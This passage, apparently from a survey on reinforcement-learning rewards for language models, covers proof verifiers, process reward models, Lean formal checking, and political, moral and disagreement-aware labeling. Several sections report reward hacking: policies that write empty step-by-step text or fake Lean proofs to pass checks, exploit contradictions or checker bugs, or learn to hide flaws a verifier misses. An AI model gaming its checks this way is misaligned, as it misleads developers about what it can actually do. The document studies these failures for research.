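| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The generator gets a small reward for admitting that a proof has failed and a much larger one for repairing it. It does best by looking for flaws and fixing them before it submits the proof.

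This formula treats a self-assessment as honest if it agrees with the verifier. If the verifier passes a flawed proof, a generator that reports the flaw and scores its own proof 0 earns a reward of 0.76, while one that scores the proof as perfect can earn 1.00. Training would therefore discourage the generator from reporting the kinds of flaws that the verifier regularly misses.

### Labels without people

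As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. DeepSeek observed that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and used this to automate the labeling. The verifier writes many independent analyses of each new proof. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, DeepSeek runs several meta-verifications and takes a majority vote on whether the flaw is real. If the votes confirm enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If they confirm no flaws, the proof gets a score of 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

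In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts entirely, and the company says the procedure's labels agreed well with expert judgements in quality checks. The company then trained the verifier on the new labels and used the improved verifier to train the next generator.

Running more analyses helps with flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If one analysis has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, 64 independent analyses all miss it only 0.1% of the time. If the chance is 1%, they all miss it 53% of the time. If the verifier never treats that kind of step as a flaw, more analyses do not help, and the proof enters the training data with a label of 1. Similarly, more samples do not correct a majority vote when the model's most common answer is wrong.

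Retraining the verifier is still better than leaving it unchanged. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong responses from weak generators but only 17% of those from stronger ones.

### Competition results and what followed

For the hardest contest problems, DeepSeek combined the trained model with a large search. The model wrote 64 proofs for each problem and 64 analyses of each proof. It then rewrote the best proofs to address the flaws the analyses reported, for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. Experts graded the final proofs.

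The model reached gold-medal level at both the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved five of six problems, and the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it solved four of six and earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with the best human score of 90. For every problem it fully solved, it produced a proof that passed all 64 analyses. On the others, it usually identified the real flaws in its own attempts.

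Because experts graded them, these results are far more convincing than DeepSeek's comparison on 91 easier problems, where DeepSeek's own verifier scored its model above GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the contest scores don't separate the effect of training from the effect of the search. Solutions to the contest problems had also been public for months when DeepSeek released the model in November 2025.

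*QED-Nano* (2026) builds on this work with a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model that also writes proofs in ordinary language. Its developers fine-tuned it on proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2 and then used RL with rubric grades. They report results close to those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. Much of the model's performance comes from extra computation at test time. According to *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), repeatedly merging several proofs into new ones and then picking a winner raised the model's score from 40.0% to 56.9%, using about 22 times as many tokens.

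*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a meta-verifier in a similar way to train a 35-billion-parameter proof grader. The grader checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every check. If the checks are independent and each misses a particular flaw half the time, the grader accepts a proof with that flaw only 0.4% of the time. But if a sound proof passes each check 95% of the time, the grader accepts it only 66% of the time. The rule therefore reduces false positives but increases false negatives. False negatives did less harm than false positives in most of the experiments with planted errors. On a held-out test, the grader scored 82.1 on a measure that combines both kinds of error, clearly beating GPT-5.5.

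### Scoring every step

A process reward model (PRM) reads a problem and a partial solution and scores the latest step. Uesato and colleagues compared rewarding steps with rewarding final answers in 2022. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI developed the idea in 2023 with PRM800K, a dataset of human-labelled steps.

GRPO with outcome rewards treats all the tokens in a response alike and provides no training signal when every attempt at a problem fails. Step scores could address both weaknesses. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every attempt at 45.6% of the MATH problems.

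To replace the outcome reward, a developer has to combine the step scores into one number. If four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, the last score is 0.8, the minimum is 0.2 and the product is 0.13. The right choice depends on what the PRM was trained to predict. Some PRMs estimate the chance that the solution will succeed, which makes the last score a natural choice. Others are trained to identify the first error, which favours the minimum.

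### Rewarding the look of logic

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on problems from AIME 2024, using only the scores from a process reward model (PRM) as the reward. They ran the experiment with two PRMs. With the first, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%.

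To find out how much of the higher reward came from style, the researchers rephrased the trained policy's responses to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. If the PRM had been rewarding the reasoning, the scores should have stayed the same.

| Responses to AIME 2025 | Mean PRM reward |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

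Training had raised the reward by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 (43%) of that increase. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the removed part to style and the rest to content. "Content" is too favorable a label, because almost none of the answers were right during training. A rephrased false argument still has the same sequence of steps and seems to progress towards a conclusion, and the PRM may have been rewarding those features too.

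The 43% is also an estimate, because it depends on the assumption that rephrasing the untrained policy's responses would not have changed their scores. A separate test supports this assumption, though it used a larger Skywork model. Rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered that model's scores by only 0.02 on average, and inserting an unfounded assumption into the reasoning lowered them by only 0.15.

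That PRM would have passed a test for sensitivity to wording, but as with rubric judges, a test on fixed responses can miss flaws that a policy learns to exploit. In a PRM's training data, steps that look careful are usually valid, but a policy can learn to write invalid steps that look careful.

The second PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, failed differently. Within 100 training steps, its reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with a sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and wrote nothing more. Because the reward was the lowest step score, a response with no mathematical claims had no wrong step to lower it. This PRM had resisted a direct attack in which the researchers searched for token sequences that would raise its scores. The same attack had raised the smaller Skywork model's scores on flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95.

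AIME problems were nearly impossible for this small policy, so it had few real improvements to find. A stronger policy or easier problems might have led to less reward hacking.

### When step scores replace the answer key

Agrawal and colleagues made that comparison with the same Qwen PRM, but trained policies of two sizes on easier problems. One method replaced the answer key with the product of the step scores. Another used this product only when every response to a problem had a wrong answer, and otherwise used the key.

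| Reward | GSM8K, 1.5B | MATH-500, 1.5B | GSM8K, 7B | MATH-500, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 71.11% | 39.80% | 92.33% | 61.67% |
| Product of step scores | 31.16% | 14.20% | 92.00% | 61.00% |
| Product only when all answers are wrong | 71.00% | 39.60% | – | – |
| VeriGate | 72.10% | 41.60% | 92.33% | 62.33% |

With step scores as the outcome reward, the small policy ended up 40 points worse on GSM8K than the one trained on answers. The larger policy lost less than a point, so this reward does not always cause a collapse. On a set of hard problems, the reward from the process reward model (PRM) rose quickly while the share of right answers barely changed. One response that exploited the reward had neatly numbered steps and locally plausible geometry, but a basic error led to the wrong answer.

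A second PRM, Math-Shepherd, could detect the hacking. On the hard problems, the hacked policy's responses averaged 0.51 under the PRM used in training but 0.03 under Math-Shepherd. Responses from the policy trained with VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Agrawal and colleagues take these scores as a sign of better reasoning, but both policies were right less than 2% of the time on these problems, so the claim depends on whether Math-Shepherd's scores are accurate.

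VeriGate also uses step scores only when all the answers are wrong, but it applies them to individual steps. It credits each step with the sum of that step's score and all later ones, and GRPO compares these sums across the group. The results suggest that the restriction on when to use PRM scores mattered most, since it restored the small policy's accuracy to 71.00% on its own.

Adding up step scores can also favor a longer response over a shorter one with higher-scoring steps. Suppose one response has ten steps that each score 0.8, and another has four that each score 0.9. If each step is credited with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, the first step gets 8.0 in the longer response and 3.6 in the shorter one. The average credit over all 14 steps is about 3.8. Every step of the shorter response is below that average, so the update would discourage all of them, even though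 each scored higher than any step in the longer response.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes evidence that such sums are a main cause of reward hacking with PRMs, and that using the minimum of the later scores instead greatly reduces it. Taking the minimum removes the reward for adding steps, but it did not stop the policy in *Reward Under Attack* from writing text without substance.

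### What a formal proof checker certifies

Persuasive wording is much less likely to get a flawed proof accepted when the proof is formal. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the stated theorem. Lean's feedback can also replace a process reward model (PRM). *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) combines a reward for the whole proof with rewards for its individual commands, which depend on where Lean reports an error.

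The kernel does not check that the formal theorem means what its author intended. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in total. Their programs produced 4,833 warnings and proved that 398 of them were real defects, such as a false theorem or contradictory assumptions. Many problems appear in several versions and one problem can trigger several warnings, so these numbers are not error rates. Half of the proven defects involved unproved assumptions or placeholders in a single collection.

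Many of the mistakes come from translating problems into Lean. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, and division by zero also gives 0, so a formula that looks right can mean something else. One formal version of a problem kept an inequality but dropped the request to determine when the two sides are equal.

Sometimes the original problem is wrong. One claimed that every integer solution of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfies

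$$x + u\sqrt{3} = (2 + \sqrt{3})^n, \qquad u = y - 2x$$

The pair x = 1, y = 4 solves the equation but makes the left side of the formula 1 + 2√3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The formula is therefore false as stated, and no prover could have solved the problem. The correct formula swaps x and u.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 defective problems to measure the effect on scores. Two provers that had solved none of the originals solved three and two of the corrected versions. Defects can also raise scores. Provers solved fewer problems when the researchers tested them on a collection whose weakened statements had been repaired. An AI system called Aristotle settled Erdős Problem 124, an open question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the formal version was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask. Nobody had noticed this until the system found a trivial proof.

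In training, a statement that cannot be proved only wastes attempts, but one with contradictory assumptions is more harmful. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a policy can earn the full reward by finding the contradiction, without doing the intended mathematics.

The software around the kernel can also have loopholes. A bug in older versions of Lean let a command report success without a properly checked proof, and at least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed proofs relied on it. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a policy that learned during training to pass the existing checks with fake proofs. Its developers added a program that inspects the structure of each proof, then resumed training from step 80. The cheating largely stopped, and more of the proofs were valid.

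Formal checking can also help grade ordinary text. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels based on Lean to train a 4-billion-parameter verifier to grade the steps of written proofs. A proof counts as correct if its Lean version compiles and another model confirms that the written steps match it. The second condition relies on a model's judgement, though comparing two versions of an argument may be easier than judging whether the argument is valid.

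Gupta and Joshi report on JURY-RL, which translates a model's majority answer into Lean and rewards that answer only if a prover can prove the translated statement. About 84.5% of the answers that passed were correct. Even so, training on this signal matched training on true answers across nine benchmarks, with averages of 35.40 and 35.56, respectively, for one model.

### Grading the reasoning or only the answer

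When a problem has a checkable answer, a developer must decide whether to grade the reasoning as well. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding only the answer encourages models to guess an answer and confirm that it fits, instead of deriving it. Under that reward, guessing is always better than giving up. The paper does not claim to have shown that training causes this behaviour, but it recommends penalising both poor reasoning and wrong answers during training.

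Even an imperfect grader of reasoning could remove many lucky guesses. In the olympiad study described earlier, 58 solutions with right answers had sound reasoning and 59 did not. A grader that accepted 90% of the sound solutions and 20% of the unsound ones would keep about 52 sound and 12 unsound solutions, reducing the unsound share from about half to 18%. But if training on this reward taught the policy to write unsound solutions that the grader accepted 80% of the time, the unsound share would rise back to 47%.

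The answer key limits the damage in that case, because a persuasive solution with a wrong answer still gets no reward. This is a reason to require sound reasoning in addition to the right answer, not in place of it. That requirement would also deny the reward to some sound solutions, particularly unusual ones that the grader fails to follow. Agrawal and colleagues' results support a more limited use, in which the reasoning grade counts only when the answer key gives the responses the same score. Their method does not address lucky guesses.

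Proofs in ordinary language have no answer key. DeepSeek's results show that a trained grader can still be useful, especially when experts check the final proofs. A formal version of the proof gives stronger protection against errors if someone has checked that the theorem is the intended one.

Grading a model's chain of thought can also make it less reliable as evidence of how the model reached its answer. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought. A developer can still require a sound argument by scoring the proof in the model's final response instead, as DeepSeek did.

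## Political, moral and legal questions where people disagree

Mathematicians would mostly agree on which mistakes a proof grader had made, but informed people disagree about whether a state should raise taxes or keep the death penalty. A model can come to favor one side of such questions even without any political training data.

### A left lean in reward models trained on facts

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, then used them to score political opinions. The training data were claims based on Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to elicit false answers, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each of these four collections, starting from Pythia base models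 of three sizes (160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters), which gave 12 combinations.

For the political test, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 13,855 pairs of statements. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in style and length. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements received a higher average reward, and the gap usually grew with model size. Three existing reward models trained on human preferences also leaned left. The larger ones leaned further, but they also differed in their training data, so size may not have been the reason.

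Fulay and colleagues searched the factual data for political content, using keywords and then manual checks. They found it in about 2% of the questions designed to elicit false answers and in less than 1% of the other collections. The science questions, for example, included 35 about climate change. They removed this material before training, so it can't explain the lean.

The researchers also tested whether style could explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negations, for example, a reward model could learn to give statements with negations lower scores. The researchers trained a very simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean on the facts written by language models, so style may explain the result there. On the other three collections, its scores had no clear relationship to those of the real reward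 models.

The lean varied by topic. Each number in the table is the sum of the study's overall estimate and its estimate for that topic. A negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher. Numbers are comparable only within a column because the two columns use different reward scales.

| Topic | Trained on facts | Trained on human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
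| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

### Three explanations for the lean

The models trained on facts leaned much further left on labour unions than on climate change, and they leaned right on the death penalty. If they leaned left mainly because they had learned to recognise truth and left-leaning positions agree with established facts more often, the lean should have been strongest on topics where science can settle more of the dispute. That explanation is still plausible for some statements about the climate. A better test would compare left-leaning and right-leaning statements that are equally accurate.

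The preference for left-leaning statements could also still be an artefact of their style. A language model wrote the political statements, and if it made the left-leaning ones sound more like an encyclopedia, a reward model trained on encyclopedic facts might prefer them for that reason. The simple model could detect only short phrases, so it might have missed this difference.

The third explanation is that the reward models inherited the lean from their base models. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled documents from six training sets and used language models to classify them. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set, by factors of 1.7 to 6.3. In The Pile, the collection used to train the Pythia models, 4.46% of documents leaned left and 1.75% leaned right. Across eight policy issues,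 the positions taken in the training data correlated at 0.88 with the positions the models expressed.

These figures depend on the classifier's accuracy. When the researchers tested it on documents with human labels, it missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, which would make the reported imbalance too small. But more than 90% of the sampled documents were neutral, so misclassifying even a small share of them as left-leaning could make the reported imbalance too large.

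Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, provide stronger evidence that reward models can inherit values. They had reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had used the same preference data to train two reward models, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favored variations of "Freedom". The base models' own word probabilities differed in the same way.

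Christian and colleagues trained reward models from both families on the same 77,000 comparisons with the same settings. The gap in values narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In other runs, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A pair of reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly, perhaps because that group's method is designed to preserve more of the base model.

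This experiment shows that a base model's biases can remain after a reward model built on it is trained on new data. It does not show where the political lean came from, because it compared individual achievement with relationships, not left with right.

Later training can also affect a model's political leanings. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that base models' policy recommendations mostly leaned left, but generally less than those of conversational models. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) argues that geopolitical bias enters after the initial training and that the language of the prompt can amplify it. Ceron and colleagues found the largest imbalance in a set of examples used to teach a model to follow instructions, although that set had fewer political documents overall.

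*Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared models with German parties using the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting advice tool, and also found that larger models leaned further left. This does little to show which of these explanations is right, because a larger model might be better at recognising facts, but it might also absorb more of the opinions in its training text.

### From the reward to the trained model

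If a reward model inherits a lean, the policy can receive it twice. When training maximizes reward with a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the base model gives a left-leaning answer 60% of the time and a right-leaning one 40% of the time. If the reward model scores the left-leaning answer 0.2 higher and β is 0.5, its odds rise from 1.5 to 2.24, and the trained policy gives it 69% of the time. A reward model with no preference would leave the share at 60%, so the base model's lean would remain.

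This calculation shows what could happen, but neither Fulay and colleagues nor Christian and colleagues used their reward models to train a policy. Their studies contain no evidence that an accidental lean in a reward model reaches the trained policy. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the lean would directly affect training only when those responses differ politically, which would rarely happen with arithmetic problems.

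A reward that deliberately targets political behaviour can change how a model behaves. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model treat both sides of US politics alike. They used two measures to score pairs of responses to matched prompts, such as a request to criticise socialism and a request to criticise capitalism. Sentiment Consistency is high if the two responses use similar framing and rhetoric, and Helpfulness Consistency is high if both engage directly with the requests.

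For some training prompts, the reward was only a score for helpfulness. For the others, it was the product of a score for balanced framing and a score for helpfulness:

$$r = r_{\text{bias}} \cdot r_{\text{help}}$$

Phan and colleagues multiply the scores for balance and helpfulness because a model rewarded only for balance can learn to hedge or refuse. Rewarding only helpfulness can instead teach a model to argue for whatever the prompt suggests. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a refusal that favours neither side gets 1 for balance and 0 for helpfulness, so the product is 0, whereas the average would be 0.5.

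Qwen3-14B was trained with GRPO on about 1,000 prompts, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. A different judge, GPT-5.5, graded the results. Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. On a separate Anthropic test of whether a model handles opposing requests comparably, the score rose from 82% to 98%.

The judge assessed balance by comparing each response with two samples on the same topic, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, which Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote. Responses halfway between the samples earned the highest reward. On a hypothetical political scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), if the left-leaning sample sat at −4 and the right-leaning one at +8, the model would learn to treat +2 as balanced. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model would inherit any such asymmetry. They audited the samples but did not test human-written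 ones.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) isolates the effect of the reward more directly. It varies the weights on selected rubric criteria, uses the resulting rewards to choose responses for fine-tuning, and scores the political lean of responses from −3 (liberal) to +3 (conservative). The same approach could test the effect of an accidental lean in the reward. Researchers could train one policy with a factual reward model like those of Fulay and colleagues, train another with the same reward model after removing its political preference, and compare the two policies' answers to political questions.

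### Moral reasoning scored by experts' rubrics

*Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* used reinforcement learning to train models on moral dilemmas. Three parties shaped the standard. Experts wrote a rubric for each dilemma, GPT-5 used the rubrics to grade sample answers, and a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to imitate GPT-5's grades. This small judge then supplied the reward:

$$r = P - N$$

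P is the weighted share of positive criteria that the response meets, and N is the weighted share of negative criteria that it triggers. A response with P at 0.6 and N at 0.25 scores 0.35. Faults can therefore lower the score as much as good points can raise it, unlike in the medical rubrics, where criteria that penalise errors carried little weight.

The small judge agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on practical dilemmas, but only 69% on questions that required reasoning within a particular ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. On those questions, the reward often differed from GPT-5's reading of the rubric, and that reading could also differ from what the experts meant.

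The study compared FlowRL, which is designed to preserve variety, with algorithms that maximize the reward, such as GRPO and the related DAPO. The table shows rubric scores for single responses.

| Model and questions | Untrained | GRPO | DAPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, practical dilemmas | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, practical dilemmas | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
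| Qwen2.5-7B, ethical theories | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ethical theories | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

FlowRL, an algorithm designed to preserve variety in a model's answers, never outscored DAPO, and the study concludes that training for moral reasoning does not inherently require such algorithms. But the scores are averages, so they can't show a loss of variety. A model that gives the same good answer eight times scores the same as one that gives eight different answers of equal quality.

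For each of several questions, the study also mapped 500 high-reward responses by meaning. In the six cases shown, responses to the moral questions formed a tight cluster, while responses to the mathematics problems were more spread out. According to the study, this suggests that good moral answers are similar to each other. The rubric could also explain the clustering. If it gives points for considering both sides and proposing a practical next step, a compromise will often score highest.

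The six matching responses mentioned earlier concerned a fashion blogger whose career would benefit if she praised a poor dress. They recommended that she write an honest but constructive review and speak privately with the brand. Some people would say she owes her readers a blunt warning, or should decline to review the dress. We can't tell whether training removed such answers, because the study does not report how varied the untrained models' recommendations were.

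FlowRL is designed to match the distribution of rewards, not of opinion, so it preserves variety only as the rubric defines it. Each response's target probability is proportional to exp(βr), where r is the reward and β here sets how strongly the policy favours higher rewards. With β at 10, answers with rewards of 0.8 and 0.7 would appear in a ratio of about 73 to 27. If the second answer's reward were only 0.3, its share would fall below 1%, even if 40% of people agreed with it.

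### Sixty out of a hundred say "offensive"

Suppose 100 people read a comment that mocks a religion, and 60 call it offensive. A developer who wants a single answer key records "offensive", as if all 100 had agreed. The policy then writes ten responses, each with a reasoning trace, and six of them conclude that the comment is offensive. With GRPO, each of those six gets an advantage of +0.82, and each of the other four gets −1.22.

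Training keeps pushing the policy towards "offensive" even after it gives that answer 60% of the time, matching the share of people who hold that view, because the reward is highest when the policy always gives that answer. When nine of ten responses agree with the key, the tenth has an advantage of −3.0.

As in the history example, training also changes the reasoning. Fewer traces mention that the comment is satire, or that it criticises an institution and not its members, and more traces focus on the hurt it could cause. Someone reading the trained model's reasoning might conclude that the case was clear, although 40 people had reasons to disagree.

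A developer can instead ask the model what share of people would call the comment offensive. Let s be its answer, q the true share, and y the label from one randomly chosen person, with 1 for "offensive" and 0 for "not offensive". The reward can be −(s − y)², as for forecasts, and the best answer is again the true one. Rewards with this property are called proper scoring rules. The expected reward is

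$$-(s-q)^2 - q(1-q)$$

The last term is the part of the penalty that comes from people disagreeing, and the model's answer does not affect it.

| Model's answer | Reward if the majority is the key | Average reward with individual labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | −0.40 |
| 60% | −0.16 | −0.24 |
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The scoring rule works only with the individual labels. If the developer first replaces them with the majority verdict, the same formula rewards certainty. The developer doesn't need 100 labels for every comment, because one label from a randomly chosen person gives a noisy reward that is right on average.

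Asking for a share also avoids a problem with GRPO. A developer might instead try to make 60% of the sampled responses say "offensive" by scoring how close the whole group comes to that figure. Every response in the group would then get the same reward, so all the advantages would be zero.

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing models could estimate such shares. They compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family with conversational models built on the same base models, asking each to predict how people had labelled hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot responses.

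On items where people were closely divided, the reasoning models did better than the conversational models in only 9 of 50 comparisons. Without examples in the prompt, the reasoning models' estimates for the chatbot task were off by 24 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for conversational models told to reason step by step. Step-by-step reasoning usually helped the conversational models, so writing out reasoning was not itself the cause of the larger errors. On a random sample of items, the results were mixed.

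Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one right answer made the reasoning models worse at representing disagreement. In a small sample of cases where reasoning models and other models differed, the reasoning models usually assumed that everyone would apply the labelling instructions in the same way, while the others considered people's different backgrounds. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because most of the reasoning models had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces rather than with the same reinforcement learning, and the comparison models had also received different training.

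The researchers also trained two much smaller models directly on the shares of human labels, with a squared-error penalty like the one above. These models were off by only 9 to 11 points on the closely divided chatbot items, but they did worse than the best large models on closely divided hate speech.

### Court rulings and moderation decisions as labels

A court ruling is a reliable record of what the court decided but a weaker guide to what it should have decided. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the US Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to uphold a Georgia law against sodomy. It overruled that decision in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003). Training a model in 1990 with rulings as the answer key would have penalised the reasoning that later prevailed.

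A developer could use more of the record than the outcome. Four of the nine justices dissented in 1986, so the model could predict how many would vote each way, or write the best argument for each side. Including the date and court in the question would also make clear that the model is predicting a decision, not judging what is just. None of these changes would correct the bias in which disputes reach a court, since people settle many cases and never bring others.

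Training can also exaggerate bias in moderation decisions. Suppose moderators remove 60% of borderline posts written in one dialect and 40% of equally borderline posts in another. A policy rewarded for matching their decisions earns the most reward by removing every borderline post in the first dialect and none in the second. If it learns to do this, the gap in removal rates grows from 20 percentage points to 100. As with other biases, the model's reasoning could cite tone or context and never mention dialect.

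With a proper scoring rule, the model would learn to predict 60% and 40%, which would hold the difference at 20 points but not remove it. The rule preserves the moderators' prejudice along with their honest disagreement, so someone still has to decide which part is prejudice. These figures are calculated from the incentive, not measured in a trained model.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI reward and measure

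Anthropic says it uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for responses closer to a set of written character traits, including some about political even-handedness that it has used since early 2024. According to *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness*, one of these traits is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. The company also puts instructions about even-handedness in Claude's system prompt, the text that developers place before a conversation. In a post about the 2026 US midterm elections, Anthropic says it trains Claude to give different viewpoints equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour.

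In late 2025, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4, using a Claude model as the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check with GPT-5 as the grader. The two models' grades differed most for Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Whether such a pair is biased depends on the standard chosen for even-handedness.

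OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that ChatGPT should have no political bias and presents an automated way to measure it. OpenAI counts it as bias when a model expresses personal opinions, covers the two sides unequally, or adds charged language. In a summary reproduced by the Civic Tech Field Guide, the company says its models stay nearly objective on neutral prompts but show moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. It reports 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. These statements are about measurement and do not establish that OpenAI uses the same score as a reward.

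Governments also influence the standard. Fortune (2025) reported that President Trump had signed an order in July 2025 barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas". The order called diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives a threat to reliable AI, a view many people would consider political.

The same model can look balanced on one test and biased on another. Phan and colleagues tested several models using both Anthropic's test and their own measures.

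| Model | Anthropic's even-handedness test | Helpfulness Consistency | Sentiment Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 72.8% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 76.3% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 78.8% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 71.5% | 25.2% |

Anthropic's test mainly checks whether a model helps both sides to the same extent, while Sentiment Consistency also depends on wording and framing. Phan and colleagues also tried Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, which made the framing more balanced but reduced helpfulness by about as much.

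Other studies use different standards for neutrality. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used three language models to classify GPT's responses in real political conversations, and the models labeled 80.8% neutral, 12.8% liberal and 6.5% conservative. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) measured whether people on both sides approved of a response. GPT's average approval was 0.72 among liberals and 0.60 among conservatives. A panel of models can therefore classify a response as neutral even when one side approves of it more than the other.

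### Choosing a standard or showing the disagreement

Training has to reward something, so some standard is unavoidable. If a developer leaves political questions out of training, the model keeps whatever lean it picked up from its earlier training text. A moderator also has to remove a post or leave it up, and a court has to decide a case. If the standard is written down, outsiders can at least criticise it and test whether the model follows it. Always presenting both sides is also a standard, and it can mislead when one side depends on a false factual claim.

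It is hard to choose a standard that people on different sides would accept. The midpoint between two American parties is easy to define, but it shifts when either party changes its positions, and it has little meaning in most other countries. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue is not necessarily the consensus. They suggest that developers could aim for the policies that a randomly selected group of people would recommend after studying an issue and deliberating, as in a citizens' assembly. That may seem fairer, but it would still produce a single recommendation on an issue where people disagree.

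The case for keeping disagreement between labelers visible is that it contains information. Ni and colleagues point out that people often label the same item differently because the item is ambiguous or their backgrounds differ, rather than because they were careless. If 60% of people find a comment offensive and 40% don't, a model that reports this split can send the comment to a person for review, while a model trained on the majority verdict would treat it like a comment that everyone found offensive.

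A developer can separate the model's estimate of people's opinions from the decision about what to do with it. For example, the model could predict what percentage of people would find a comment offensive, and the platform could remove comments above a published threshold, such as 70%. Users could then argue about the threshold, and the platform could change it without retraining the model. This separation is harder for an essay on abortion, because the model has to choose which arguments to include and how to word them, and no single number describes the result.

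The estimate also depends on whom the developer asks. Suppose 10 of 100 annotators belong to the religion that a comment mocks. Nine of those ten call the comment offensive, as do 27 of the other 90. That is 90% of the annotators the comment targets but 36% of all annotators, well below the platform's threshold. A model trained on the pooled labels would learn to report 36%. To report both figures, it would need training data that shows which group each label came from.
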